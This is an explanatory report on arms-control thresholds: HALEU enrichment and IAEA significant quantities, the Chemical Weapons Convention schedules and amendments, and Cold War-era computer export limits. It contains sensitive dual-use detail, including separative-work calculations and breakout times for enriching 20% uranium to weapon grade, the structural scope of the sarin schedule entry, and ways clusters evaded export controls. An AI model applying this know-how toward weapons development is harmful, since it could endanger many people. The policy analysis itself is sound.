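The IAEA's first glossary, in 1980, put the line at 20%. How the agency arrived at its figures is less clear. Lyman (2025), in *'HALEU' type of Uranium and Weapons risk*, calls the origins of its safeguards system "murky" and presents a newly declassified document, nearly fifty years old, as important evidence about them. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), which published his article, describes the document as the NRC's comments on a State Department cable about IAEA safeguards and uranium with a high fissile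 content. Judging by its age, it dates from the years when the IAEA was settling its significant quantities. Lyman argues that it strengthens the case for an urgent international review of reactors that need uranium enriched to between 10% and 20%.

There is also a technical argument for fuel enriched to just under 20%, at least in research reactors. Fuel enriched to 90% is weapon-grade, but lowering the enrichment leaves more uranium-238 in the fuel, some of which turns into plutonium in the reactor. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American policy group, compares the two risks to a see-saw. Glaser (2006), in *On the Proliferation Potential of Uranium Fuel for Research Reactors*, examined the case for just under 20% by assessing the fresh uranium and the plutonium together, for fuels from slightly enriched to weapon-grade. Such analysis can help an operator choose a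 fuel, but it cannot show that uranium at 19.75% is useless for weapons, even though the IAEA's term "indirect-use" roughly implies that it is.

### The dispute over fuel below 20%

Many of the reactors that companies now want to build need high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), the more enriched part of the LEU range. The American Nuclear Society (2024) puts its lower limit at 5%, while Kemp and colleagues put it at 10%. Very small reactors lose so many neutrons that some could not start up on ordinary fuel. Most designers prefer 19.75%, because more uranium-235 eases almost every other design constraint, but fuel enriched to 20% would be HEU, which would be politically unwelcome.

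In their 2024 article, Kemp, Lyman, the hydrogen bomb designer Richard Garwin and two co-authors argued that the practical limit for weapons lies below 20%. They wrote that the old exemption suited research reactors that held little fuel, but that a new power reactor may hold hundreds or thousands of kilograms, and a single one might contain enough for a weapon.

"The weapons potential of high-assay low-enriched uranium," published in Science in 2024, proposed restricting power reactor fuel to enrichments below 10–12%. It recommended that if companies still used higher enrichments, large amounts should be protected like weapons-usable highly enriched uranium (HEU). Current US and international standards place high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU) in Category II at most, which requires security that detects a theft early, while Category I requires security that prevents one. The paper also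 asked Congress to order a new study by weapons-laboratory experts, with independent review.

The most contested claim in the article was that a country with such fuel could be "only days away from a bomb". The IAEA's estimate for LEU is three to twelve months, because the agency assumes that the state would have to enrich the material first. If Kemp and colleagues are right that it would not, the IAEA's estimates for direct-use material apply. These are seven to ten days for metal and one to three weeks for unirradiated compounds, so "days" would fit metal fuel better than oxide. The disagreement about time is therefore mostly about whether the fuel is direct-use material.

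The American Nuclear Society called the claim inflammatory and unsupported. It objected that building an explosive from reactor fuel would be very complex, and impossible with some types of fuel. It also accused Kemp and colleagues of defining "weapons-usable" solely by whether the material has a finite critical mass. That can't be quite right, because they say uranium has a finite critical mass from about 6% enrichment, yet they proposed a limit of 10–12%.

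The society's argument from past use is also weaker than it looks. It wrote that research reactors around the world had used HALEU for more than sixty years with no evidence of attempted diversion. According to Brown and Glaser, most reactors that the United States supplied ran on HEU for much of that period, and those that used HALEU held far less of it than the planned power reactors would.

The society had a better point about who should move the line. If the United States alone adopted 10–12%, the IAEA's SQs and other countries' rules would stay as they were. American reactor companies would have to redesign their products while foreign competitors sold fuel enriched to 19.75%. The society also complained that the article both asked for a study and announced its result. The article did say that its figure rested on the information available now, but a reviewer who received that request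 would know what answer was expected.

Jill Hruby, then head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons, replied to both sides in a letter that NNSA (2025) also posted. She wrote that the risk depends on the reactor type and the fuel's quantity and form, as well as its enrichment. The agency was finalising plans to commission a report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. No public version seems to have appeared by November 2026.

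Lyman has continued to argue for stricter protection. *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* (Lyman, 2025) reports that public documents from the American national laboratories describe using HALEU directly in weapons as impractical but not impossible. If that is accurate, experiments alone will not settle where the line belongs, because someone must also decide whether a treaty should control material that a determined state could use with difficulty.

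Meanwhile, governments and companies are building an industry around the existing line. According to World Nuclear News' *Radiant and NASA awarded US HALEU allocations* (2026), a third round of US HALEU allocations will supply a NASA mission to Mars and a small reactor for the US Air Force. The Government Accountability Office noted in August 2026 that federal laws direct the Department of Energy to support domestic HALEU production.

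The enrichment company Urenco signed a contract on 12 November 2026 to enrich uranium for Blykalla, a Swedish firm that plans to build its first commercial reactor in the United States. The new plant at Capenhurst, in Britain, should open in 2031. Patel (2026) notes in *Blykalla Secures World's First HALEU Enrichment Contract for a Commercial Lead-Cooled Reactor* that neither company disclosed the enrichment of the fuel, so outsiders cannot tell whether it would meet a limit of 12%. Kemp and colleagues had warned that industry needed an answer on the limit before it designed its reactors. Each contract for fuel near 20% will make a lower limit more expensive to introduce.

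### Nine tenths of the work

So far the question has been whether anyone could use uranium below 20% as it is. For a state that can enrich it, the more important figure is how much work remains. Enrichment plants measure this in separative work units (SWU). A plant takes in feed, usually natural uranium, and splits it into a product with more uranium-235 and a waste stream, called tails, with less. Let F, P and T be the masses of feed, product and tails in kilograms, and f, p and t the fraction of uranium-235 in each. The separative work W is

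W = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1)·ln(x/(1 − x)).

The function V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and grows as the mixture approaches purity in either one. W is the total value of what comes out of the plant minus the value of what goes in. The plant conserves both total uranium and uranium-235, so F = P + T and F/P = (p − t)/(f − t).

Suppose a plant makes 1 kg of uranium enriched to 20% from natural uranium at 0.711%, with tails at 0.3%. It needs 0.197/0.00411 = 47.9 kg of feed and leaves 46.9 kg of tails. The value function V is 0.832 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed. The separative work W is then 0.832 + 270.9 − 233.4, or 38.3 SWU. The product contains 0.2 kg of uranium-235, so each kilogram of uranium-235 required 192 SWU. The same calculation for 90% gives 192.9 SWU per kilogram of product and 214 per kilogram of uranium-235.

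| Enrichment | SWU per kg of uranium | SWU per kg of uranium-235 | Share of the work for 90% already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 5.3 | 132 | 66% |
| 10% | 17.3 | 173 | 83% |
| 20% | 38.3 | 192 | 90% |
| 60% | 125.4 | 209 | 98% |
| 90% | 192.9 | 214 | 100% |

Dividing 192 by 214 gives 89.7%, slightly less than the 90% in the last column. The column allows for the uranium-235 that the plant loses to tails between 20% and 90%, so the plant has to start that step with a little more material. With tails of 0.2%, the share at 20% would be 91%, so the result depends little on the tails level the operator chooses.

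Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. At 20% enrichment, only four atoms of uranium-238 remain for each atom of uranium-235, and most of the separation needed to reach 90% is done. Producing 1 kg of uranium enriched to 90% takes 218 kg of natural uranium, but only 4.6 kg of uranium already enriched to 20%.

A plant that needs a year to produce a given amount of 90% enriched uranium from natural uranium would need about four months starting from 4% and five weeks starting from 20%, not counting the time to reconfigure the plant. The IAEA's definitions do not reflect this difference, since natural uranium and uranium enriched to 19.9% have the same significant quantity (SQ) and, in 2001, had the same detection goal.

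The American government dilutes surplus HEU into HALEU for industry, as NNSA's *DNN Sentinel* (2026) describes. Mixing 1 kg of uranium enriched to 90% with 3.7 kg of natural uranium gives 4.7 kg at 19.75%. Making those 4.7 kg from natural uranium would take 177 SWU, against 193 for the original kilogram, so the dilution undoes only about 8% of the enrichment work. But a thief without an enrichment plant could not reverse the dilution, so it still limits who could use the material.

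### From diffusion to centrifuges

The number of SWU needed to reach 20% follows from the formula, so it is the same today as in 1954, but the cost of each SWU has changed enormously. Early American plants used gaseous diffusion, in which pumps push uranium hexafluoride gas through a porous barrier. Molecules containing uranium-235 are lighter and move about 0.4% faster, so each pass enriches the gas only slightly, and the plant has to repeat it more than a thousand times. A centrifuge spins the gas at high speed, which pushes the heavier molecules towards the wall. A single machine separates the isotopes far better than a diffusion stage.

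Gaseous diffusion takes around 2,400 kilowatt-hours per separative work unit (SWU), and modern centrifuges take around 50. Producing 20% enriched uranium that contains 25 kg of uranium-235 takes 4,790 SWU. Over a year, that requires an average of 1.3 megawatts by diffusion or 27 kilowatts by centrifuge, and the centrifuge figure is roughly what twenty American homes use. Diffusion plants also had to be huge. The French plant at Tricastin used about as much electricity as three nuclear reactors produce, until centrifuges replaced it in 2012. The last American diffusion plant closed in 2013.

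Large centrifuge plants are still easy to find, but small ones can be hard to find. Zhang (2026), in *China to operate two more large enrichment plants*, used satellite images to date the construction of a new centrifuge plant at Lanzhou from about October 2024 to February 2026. The Nautilus Institute's *The DPRK Enrichment Program*, from the early 2000s, contrasted North Korea's reactors and reprocessing plant, large facilities where IAEA inspectors had already worked, with an enrichment programme whose sites outsiders could neither count nor locate. Iran built Fordow inside a mountain, and the public learned of it only in 2009, when the American, British and French leaders revealed it.

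Enrichment has become cheaper but not common. Kemp and colleagues still counted only a small handful of countries that control the capacity to enrich fuel to higher levels. But when a state has centrifuges, its staying below 20% gives other governments much less warning than it would have in the 1950s, although uranium at 20% is physically no different.

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran therefore did not rely on the 20% line. They limited Iran to 3.67% enrichment and a stockpile of 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride for fifteen years, and for ten years they allowed it to enrich with only 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type. They chose this combination of limits so that Iran would need about a year to produce enough HEU for one weapon. Hafstad had also limited both enrichment and quantity, but he did not need to limit centrifuges, because none of his customers could enrich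 uranium in 1954.

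## Chemical weapons: molecular structure and intended purpose

Nuclear safeguards can work from a short list of isotopes, but no list of poisons can be complete, because chemists can always design new ones. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore defines a chemical weapon by what the owner intends to do with the chemical. Under the convention, a factory's duty to report a chemical and admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) depends mostly on the chemical's molecular structure and the amount.

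### The general purpose criterion

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention defines a toxic chemical as any chemical, regardless of its origin or method of production, that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its chemical action on life processes. A precursor is any reactant used at any stage in making a toxic chemical. All toxic chemicals and precursors are chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and the exception applies only if their types and quantities fit those purposes.

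This rule is the general purpose criterion. Article II lists four kinds of permitted purpose:

- industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful activities
- protection against chemical weapons, such as testing gas masks
- military uses that do not rely on poisoning as a method of warfare
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control

*What is a chemical weapon?*, a 2018 post on the disarmament blog The Trench, points out that the treaty treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless one of the four permitted purposes applies. According to the post, this criterion was meant to cover chemicals not yet invented as well as known ones. Some draft AI treaties use a comparable legal presumption of prohibition.

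Inspectors can check the condition about types and quantities. A laboratory that tests gas masks may need a few grams of nerve agent. If it held 200 kg, an inspector would have good reason to doubt that the agent was for testing masks, whatever the laboratory's paperwork showed.

### Three schedules

The convention's three schedules list toxic chemicals and precursors to guide declarations and inspections. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* states that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

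A chemical is a candidate for Schedule 1 if a state has developed, produced, stockpiled or used it as a weapon. It is also a candidate if it poses a high risk because it closely resembles a listed agent, is toxic enough to serve as a weapon, or is a precursor used in the last stage of making a listed agent. A further criterion is that the chemical has little or no permitted use. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry does not produce in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that pose a risk and that industry may produce in large quantities.

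A chemical's schedule depends as much on its commercial use as on its danger. Armies used phosgene as a weapon in the First World War, which meets the first criterion for Schedule 1, but it is in Schedule 3 because manufacturers of foams, plastics and medicines need it. Schedule 3 also includes triethanolamine, an ingredient in personal care products.

The quantities that trigger declaration and inspection are in the convention's Verification Annex, which the OPCW publishes with the full text.

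| Chemicals | Examples | Declaration above | Routine inspection above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, ricin | 100 g a year for research or medicine | All declared facilities |
| Schedule 2, part A, with an asterisk | BZ, an incapacitating drug | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, rest of part A | Amiton, a nerve agent | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, part B (precursors) | Thiodiglycol | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
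| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Many pesticides | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other unlisted organic chemicals, site total | Many solvents | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

A state may also never hold more than 1 tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals combined, or acquire more than 1 tonne in a year. It must do most of its production at a single small facility, where no reaction vessel may exceed 100 litres and the equipment may not be set up to run continuously. An inspector can check these equipment rules by looking. Laboratories that make less than 100 g a year for research or medicine do not have to declare anything.

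The thresholds for Schedules 2 and 3 are planning figures, not the amounts at which chemicals become dangerous. One tonne of phosgene, far below its 30-tonne threshold, could kill a great many people. Lower thresholds would cover many more ordinary factories, and the OPCW could not inspect them all. The IAEA's significant quantity is also a planning figure, but the IAEA tried to base it on the amount needed for one weapon.

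Inspections become lighter further down the table. The OPCW gives 48 hours' notice before inspecting a Schedule 2 plant and may stay for 96 hours. For Schedule 3 it gives 120 hours' notice and may stay for 24 hours. Each year it may inspect no more than three plus 5% of a country's declared Schedule 3 and unlisted-chemical sites, up to a maximum of 20, which a country reaches at 340 sites. In a country with 1,000 sites, the OPCW could therefore inspect the average site at most once every 50 years.

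### One entry, thousands of molecules

Some entries in the schedules name a single chemical, such as phosgene, while others describe a family of related chemicals. The first entry in Schedule 1 covers sarin and its relatives under the formula "O-Alkyl (≤C10, incl. cycloalkyl) alkyl (Me, Et, n-Pr or i-Pr)-phosphonofluoridates".

The last word describes the part that all members share, a phosphorus atom bonded to a fluorine atom and doubly bonded to an oxygen atom. The phosphorus atom also has two alkyl groups, which vary between members and consist only of carbon and hydrogen joined by single bonds. One group attaches directly to the phosphorus and must be methyl, ethyl, normal propyl or isopropyl, which have one, two, three and three carbon atoms. The other attaches through a second oxygen atom and may have up to ten carbon atoms, in a straight chain, a branched chain or a ring. Sarin has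 methyl in the first position and isopropyl in the second. Soman, another nerve agent, has methyl and a branched group with six carbon atoms.

Without rings, there is one alkyl group with one carbon atom, one with two, two with three, four with four, and so on up to 507 with ten, for a total of 879. Each can be combined with any of the four groups in the other position, so the entry covers 4 × 879 = 3,516 molecules without rings. Rings add many more, as do the mirror-image forms of some molecules.

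Most of these molecules have probably never existed, but the entry covers all of them. By comparison, the *Handbook on Chemicals* page from India's national authority for the convention (NACWC) reports that states declared 2,236 scheduled chemicals across all three schedules between 1997 and the end of 2023.

The sarin entry allows up to ten carbon atoms in the second position, so a molecule with eleven falls outside it, although the difference is slight. A broader entry in Schedule 2 covers other chemicals in which a phosphorus atom carries one methyl, ethyl or propyl group and no further carbon atoms. This entry also covers a common flame retardant, and it explicitly exempts an insecticide called fonofos. The eleven-carbon molecule would therefore face weaker reporting rules than sarin, but under Article II it would still be a weapon if somebody meant to poison people with it.

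### Checking a molecule by software

A customs officer usually sees a name on a form, and one chemical can have many names. Stimson Center's *The Nonproliferation Cheminformatics Compliance Tool (NCCT) Proof-of-Concept* (2023) gives eleven for pinacolyl alcohol, a Schedule 2 precursor. The American Chemical Society's Chemical Abstracts Service also assigns registry numbers to chemicals, but each salt, mirror-image form or isotopically labelled version of a chemical has a different number. The OPCW's *Scheduled chemicals and riot control agents* (2024), a visual guide for diplomats, reports advice from the organisation's scientific board against relying on these numbers alone to decide what the schedules cover.

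Software avoids the problem by comparing structures. It converts a name or number into a diagram, with atoms as points and bonds as lines, and standardises the diagram so that a salt and its parent molecule match. It then searches for the shared part of each listed family and checks the groups attached at the variable positions. For the sarin entry, it would look for the phosphorus, fluorine and oxygen atoms in the right arrangement, check that the group on the phosphorus is one of the permitted four, and count the carbon atoms in the other group.

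Stimson, an American policy institute, tested its prototype with chemists from American University in 2022, using eight control lists. The prototype could identify chemicals quickly in the right circumstances, but it could not extract a chemical's name from a customs form, and users often had to look up a structure elsewhere first. American University has since released a free web application by the chemist Stefano Costanzi, who worked on the same problem with Stimson. The application checks chemicals against the convention's schedules and two other international lists.

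Stimson notes that the OPCW's database lists known members of each family individually, so it can miss a newly made chemical. A tool that stores the family's formula would recognise it. Stimson also says that families can cover a potentially infinite number of molecules. This is an exaggeration for the sarin entry, where the ten-carbon limit makes the number finite, though still very large.

Software can classify a molecule only after someone has identified it. At a Schedule 2 plant, inspectors take samples to check for undeclared scheduled chemicals. A mass spectrometer breaks the molecules into charged fragments, and the inspectors compare the pattern of fragments with a reference library. This is about as close as chemical inspection comes to measuring uranium's gamma rays. Two competent laboratories should agree on whether a sample contains sarin and whether sarin is in Schedule 1.

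### Chlorine and thiodiglycol

Chlorine is in none of the schedules. Factories do not have to report it as an unlisted organic chemical either, because it contains no carbon. The Trench puts world production, trade and consumption at more than 55 million tonnes a year and argues that no inspection system could cope with such volumes. It adds that none of the negotiators in the late 1980s and early 1990s expected anyone to use chlorine as a weapon again.

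In January 2026 an OPCW report found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian military helicopter had dropped a cylinder of chlorine on Kafr Zeita in October 2016. According to EEAS's *Syria* (2026), a statement from the European Union's diplomatic service, the attack injured 35 people named in the report and affected dozens more. UN News' *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian Government was behind deadly chlorine gas attack* describes an earlier OPCW finding that a helicopter dropped two chlorine cylinders on residential buildings in Douma in April 2018, and that 43 civilians died.

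Under Article II, the chlorine in those cylinders was a chemical weapon, although the same substance is not one when it is intended for purifying water. Evidence about the helicopters and where they dropped the cylinders distinguished the two, and nobody could have collected that evidence at a chlorine plant. The general purpose criterion led to the correct classification, but only after people had died.

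The convention is also meant to prevent such attacks by requiring states to ensure that people use all toxic chemicals, listed or not, only for permitted purposes, as OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* explains. A government might do this by requiring chlorine suppliers to secure their stocks or report suspicious orders. However, such rules will not stop a state that plans to use chlorine itself.

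Thiodiglycol is a harder case before any attack has happened. It is an ingredient of water-based inks, dyes and plastics, and also a precursor of sulfur mustard, the blister agent of the First World War. It is listed in part B of Schedule 2, so a plant that uses 8 tonnes a year has to declare its use but is not subject to routine inspections, while a plant that uses 12 tonnes is subject to both requirements.

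Suppose a plant declares 50 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year for ink. The inspector can compare deliveries with ink production, and if the ink accounts for only 30 tonnes, she can ask what happened to the other 20. The declaration must also give the purpose and the type of product, and name the countries to which the plant exports. The inspector checks whether the company's account is consistent because no instrument can distinguish thiodiglycol meant for ink from thiodiglycol meant for mustard gas.

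Inspectors have limited powers on routine visits. The OPCW describes these inspections as cooperative, with teams checking declarations rather than investigating. Under the convention, a state that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection anywhere on the other's territory, and the other state may not refuse.

### The Novichok amendment

On 4 March 2018 a Novichok nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and others in Salisbury, England. A second exposure in nearby Amesbury on 30 June killed Dawn Sturgess. According to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, the Soviet Union had developed the Novichok agents during the Cold War, years before the convention entered into force in 1997, but they were in none of its schedules at the time of the poisonings.

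The Novichok poisoning in Salisbury was already illegal because Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention covers any toxic chemical not intended for a permitted purpose. But a laboratory that made a Novichok and described the work as research had no specific duty to declare it. Novichoks were then unlisted organic chemicals containing phosphorus and fluorine, which had to be declared only if production exceeded 30 tonnes. That threshold is 300,000 times the 100 g at which a research laboratory must declare a Schedule 1 chemical.

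The ordinary way to amend the convention is very slow. Under Article XV, a third of the parties must support holding a special conference. The conference can adopt an amendment only if a majority of all parties vote for it and none votes against it. The amendment enters into force only after all the states that voted for it have ratified it. The negotiators did not want updates to the lists to depend on this process, so they created a simplified procedure for the Annex on Chemicals and for technical matters in the other annexes. The Novichok proposal followed the simplified procedure.

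| Date | Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October 2018 | The United States, Canada and the Netherlands submit a proposal | |
| 14 December 2018 | The OPCW's director-general circulates an evaluation | 60 days |
| 14 January 2019 | The Executive Council recommends adoption | 90 days from the proposal |
| By about mid-April 2019 | One state objects | 90 days from the recommendation |
| 27 November 2019 | The conference of all parties adopts the change | Its next session |
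| 10 December 2019 | The director-general notifies the parties | |
| 7 June 2020 | The change enters into force | 180 days from notification |

The dates come from the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) and *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019). The change entered into force 600 days after the proposal and 826 days after the attack. Even an unopposed change takes about a year. If nobody had objected, the proposal would have passed automatically in April 2019 and entered into force in about October, roughly eight months earlier than it did.

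The OPCW's decision does not name the state that objected. Fox News' *Nerve agent Novichok* reports that Russia initially opposed the change but relented after making its own proposal. Russia had submitted a list of additions in November 2018, but another objection stopped that proposal too. After consulting the three original sponsors, Russia submitted a modified version in September 2019. According to the OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), the conference adopted it on the same day as the first proposal. Chemistry World reported that these were the first chemicals added to the annex since 1997.

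The two proposals became four new entries. These were two broad families with variable groups, one individual chemical, and a group of carbamate nerve agents, which have a different basic structure. According to Costanzi Research, the website of Costanzi's group, the change brought these agents under the declaration and verification rules, which are particularly strict for Schedule 1. Unlike an addition to the IAEA's list of special fissionable material, the change binds all parties, including any that objected.

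In August 2020, about ten weeks after the new entries took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related agent that appears to have fallen outside them. Once again, the attack was illegal under Article II even though the substance was not in the schedules.

### Drugs that act on the brain

Tear gas irritates the eyes and airways, and the effect passes soon after a person leaves the cloud. The convention calls such chemicals riot control agents, and the OPCW's scientific board judged that 17 of 60 candidates fitted the definition. Police may use them, but soldiers may not use them as a method of warfare, so whether a canister of tear gas is lawful depends on how it is used. At the OPCW's conference in November 2026, the British government accused Russia of using riot control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine, according to the Department for Energy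 Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. It based the accusation on a Ukrainian national report whose methods, it said, met the OPCW's standards.

Some governments became interested in using drugs that act on the central nervous system, such as anaesthetics and strong painkillers, to subdue people without shooting them. Nobody can control how much of such a drug each person inhales when it is sprayed into a room, and a dose that puts one person to sleep can kill another. In 2002 Russian forces used chemicals of this type to end a siege at a Moscow theatre. LatestLY, an Indian news site, quotes the US State Department as saying 129 hostages died in the siege.

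Most of the drugs are not in the schedules, though a few such as BZ are, and hospitals need many of them. The dispute was therefore about whether spraying them could count as law enforcement, one of the four permitted purposes. On 1 December 2021 the conference adopted the OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), under which aerosolised use is inconsistent with that purpose. The decision applies based on what a drug does and how and why it is released, rather than on a list of molecules.

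According to the Russian state news agency TASS, the country's envoy, Alexander Shulgin, complained that the decision did not specify the chemicals it covered, and that there were about 10,000 such substances in farming, medicine and other areas. In 2020, Russia had argued that states should first agree on the meaning of terms such as "central nervous system-acting chemicals" and "temporary disabling effect", and then amend the convention, including Article II. Dando (2020), a British scholar of chemical and biological weapons, quotes this argument in slides.

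Part of this objection is weak, because the decision concerns law enforcement and does not restrict farming or medicine. An anaesthetist could still give patients gas. The complaint about missing definitions is stronger. Most drugs that affect the brain also affect the rest of the body, and a police force that develops a new irritant could not use Costanzi's software to find out whether the decision covers it.

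Russia's remedy of amending the treaty, however, would have given every state a veto. The 2021 vote was 85 to 10, in an organisation that had 193 members (OPCW, 2021). An amendment would have needed at least 97 votes in favour and none against, so it would have failed on both counts. The supporters instead adopted an interpretation of the treaty's existing words, which was possible because the general purpose criterion is so broad. The drawback is that Russia and the other opponents can continue to dispute that interpretation.

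### Is structure as fixed as critical mass?

The schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention identify chemicals by their molecular structure. A sarin molecule has 18 atoms in a fixed arrangement, and sarin is as poisonous now as it was when the treaty took effect in 1997. An entry in the schedules therefore keeps its meaning, and laboratories in different countries can apply it in the same way.

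The set of dangerous chemicals is much less stable than the set of dangerous nuclear materials. Physicists long ago mapped the isotopes that last long enough to be useful in a weapon, and in recent decades the IAEA has needed to start monitoring only two more materials, neptunium and americium. Chemists cannot do the same for molecules, because by a common estimate 10⁶⁰ drug-sized molecules are possible, and nobody will ever test more than a tiny fraction of them for toxicity. Britain's statement in November 2026 named artificial intelligence among the technologies that could change the nature of the threat.

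Family entries cover some of this growth because they include molecules that no one has made yet. They work well when a new agent is a small variation on a known one. The Novichoks contain the same phosphorus-fluorine bond as sarin, but the rest of the molecule differs enough to put them outside the sarin entry, and the Navalny case suggests that their designers could also make agents outside the 2019 entries. Much broader families would cover more new agents, but they would also include more pesticides, medicines and flame retardants, each of which would need an exemption or add to the inspectors' work.

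Because the general purpose criterion depends on intended purpose, it has covered Novichoks since the convention entered into force, and it covers poisons that no one has yet thought of. But investigators have to infer intent, and in most cases where they have done so convincingly, an attack had already happened. They usually express their conclusion as a degree of confidence, such as the OPCW's "reasonable grounds" in Syria.

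The convention reduces the need to judge intent in some cases. Its definition of a chemical weapons production facility covers plants that make Schedule 1 chemicals and those that make any other chemical that could serve as a weapon and has no permitted use above 1 tonne a year. For such a chemical, the scale of the plant is strong evidence of its purpose, so an inspector doesn't need to know the owner's intent. This does not help with chlorine or thiodiglycol, which have large legitimate markets, or with an assassin who needs only milligrams.

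Britain considers it highly likely that Russia killed Alexei Navalny in 2024 with epibatidine, a toxin that is in none of the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules. Schedule 1 includes only two toxins from living things, ricin and saxitoxin. In October 2026, the British foreign ministry's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* supported a draft decision to create a network of laboratories that can identify such toxins. The laboratories would need samples, so they could begin work only after a suspected poisoning.

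## Export limits on computer performance

Governments tried to control computing power long before anyone proposed limits for AI. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted sales of fast computers to the Soviet bloc through CoCom, a committee in Paris. CoCom kept a common list of sensitive goods from 1949 until 1994. In 1984 the United States and Japan, then the two main makers of supercomputers, also agreed to coordinate their sales to other countries. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) explains that controlling sales was fairly simple at first, because only a few supercomputers existed and American firms had built almost all of them. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary forum of 33 countries, replaced CoCom in 1996, but its members cannot block each other's sales.

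### What the limit measured

From 1991 the US Commerce Department rated computers by their Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The maker calculated the rating from a formula, without having to run a program on the machine. The rating was the number of operations the processor could perform in a second if nothing slowed it down, with less weight given to operations on shorter numbers. A 32-bit operation, for example, counted as two-thirds of a 64-bit one.

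An exporter could therefore work out the rating before a sale, but it was only a rough guide to what the computer could do. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the rating depended heavily, if not exclusively, on the processor's clock rate. The rating left out the time needed to fetch data from memory and the speed of the connections between processors. Experts the Defense Department brought together in 1997 found that actual performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two.

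MTOPS was a proxy for military usefulness. The American government used fast computers to simulate nuclear explosions, break codes, and design submarines and aircraft. A study for the Commerce and Defense Departments listed 172 military applications that ran on machines of up to 28,000 MTOPS.

Computing power was only part of what nuclear weapons work required. McLoughlin and Fergusson point out that the designers of the first atomic weapons used slide rules, and that simulating a nuclear explosion requires data from real tests, which few countries have. According to an Energy Department study cited in GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), fast computers were likely to help China's weapons programme most, especially if a treaty banned testing. A new nuclear state could probably build only simple weapons, and personal computers were adequate for those.

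The same computer was thus more dangerous in some countries than in others, and from 1996 the United States sorted countries into four tiers. Close allies in tier 1 needed no licence, and tier 4, which included Iran and North Korea, faced a near-total ban. Most of the argument was about the limits for tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Israel.

### Seven increases in eight years

The limits below come from GAO, McLoughlin and Fergusson, and two Federal Register notices by the Bureau of Export Administration, *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) and *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001). The bureau was the part of the Commerce Department that issued licences.

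| Date of decision | Licence needed above | Exports covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS | General limit |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | General limit |
| October 1995 | 7,000 MTOPS | Civilian buyers in tier 3 (2,000 for military buyers) |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS | Civilian buyers in tier 3 (6,500 for military buyers) |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS | Civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | All buyers in tier 3 |
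| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | All buyers in tier 3 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | All buyers in tier 3 |

The limit rose 974-fold, doubling about every ten months. It rose faster than the performance of single processors, partly because later limits had to allow for ordinary business computers with many processors.

The limit rose repeatedly, mainly because mass-market computers kept exceeding it. A personal computer with a 350 megahertz Pentium II chip, a common model in 1998, rated 408 MTOPS, more than twice the level that had defined a high performance computer six years earlier. By 2004 most new desktop machines rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS.

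Officials tried to set the limit just above the performance of computers that would soon be widely available. In August 2000 they expected computers with eight processors and 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early the next year, so they set the limit at 28,000. In January 2002 they chose 190,000 because they expected many servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors to reach the market. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) checked this forecast with the ten companies the government had named as likely makers, and found that only one, Unisys, was producing such a machine. The Commerce Department had relied on information from the industry.

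Defense officials told GAO that they based the limit of 190,000 MTOPS on the market and on what they thought they could control, not on military uses. Computers at or below that level could meet 98% of the Defense Department's own military computing needs. A 2001 National Nuclear Security Administration report had concluded that machines with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to China's weapon designers. The new limit was 19 times as high. Computers that could do weapons calculations had become too common to control, though the calculations were still dangerous.

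### Clusters

A buyer could also get past the limit without buying any controlled machine, by networking ordinary computers into a cluster in which each works on part of a problem. GAO reported in 2000 that people had built clusters from readily available parts with ratings of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit for tier 3. Its report included a photograph of a cluster at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, estimated that clustering added only 10–30% to the cost of the computers. It warned that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security".

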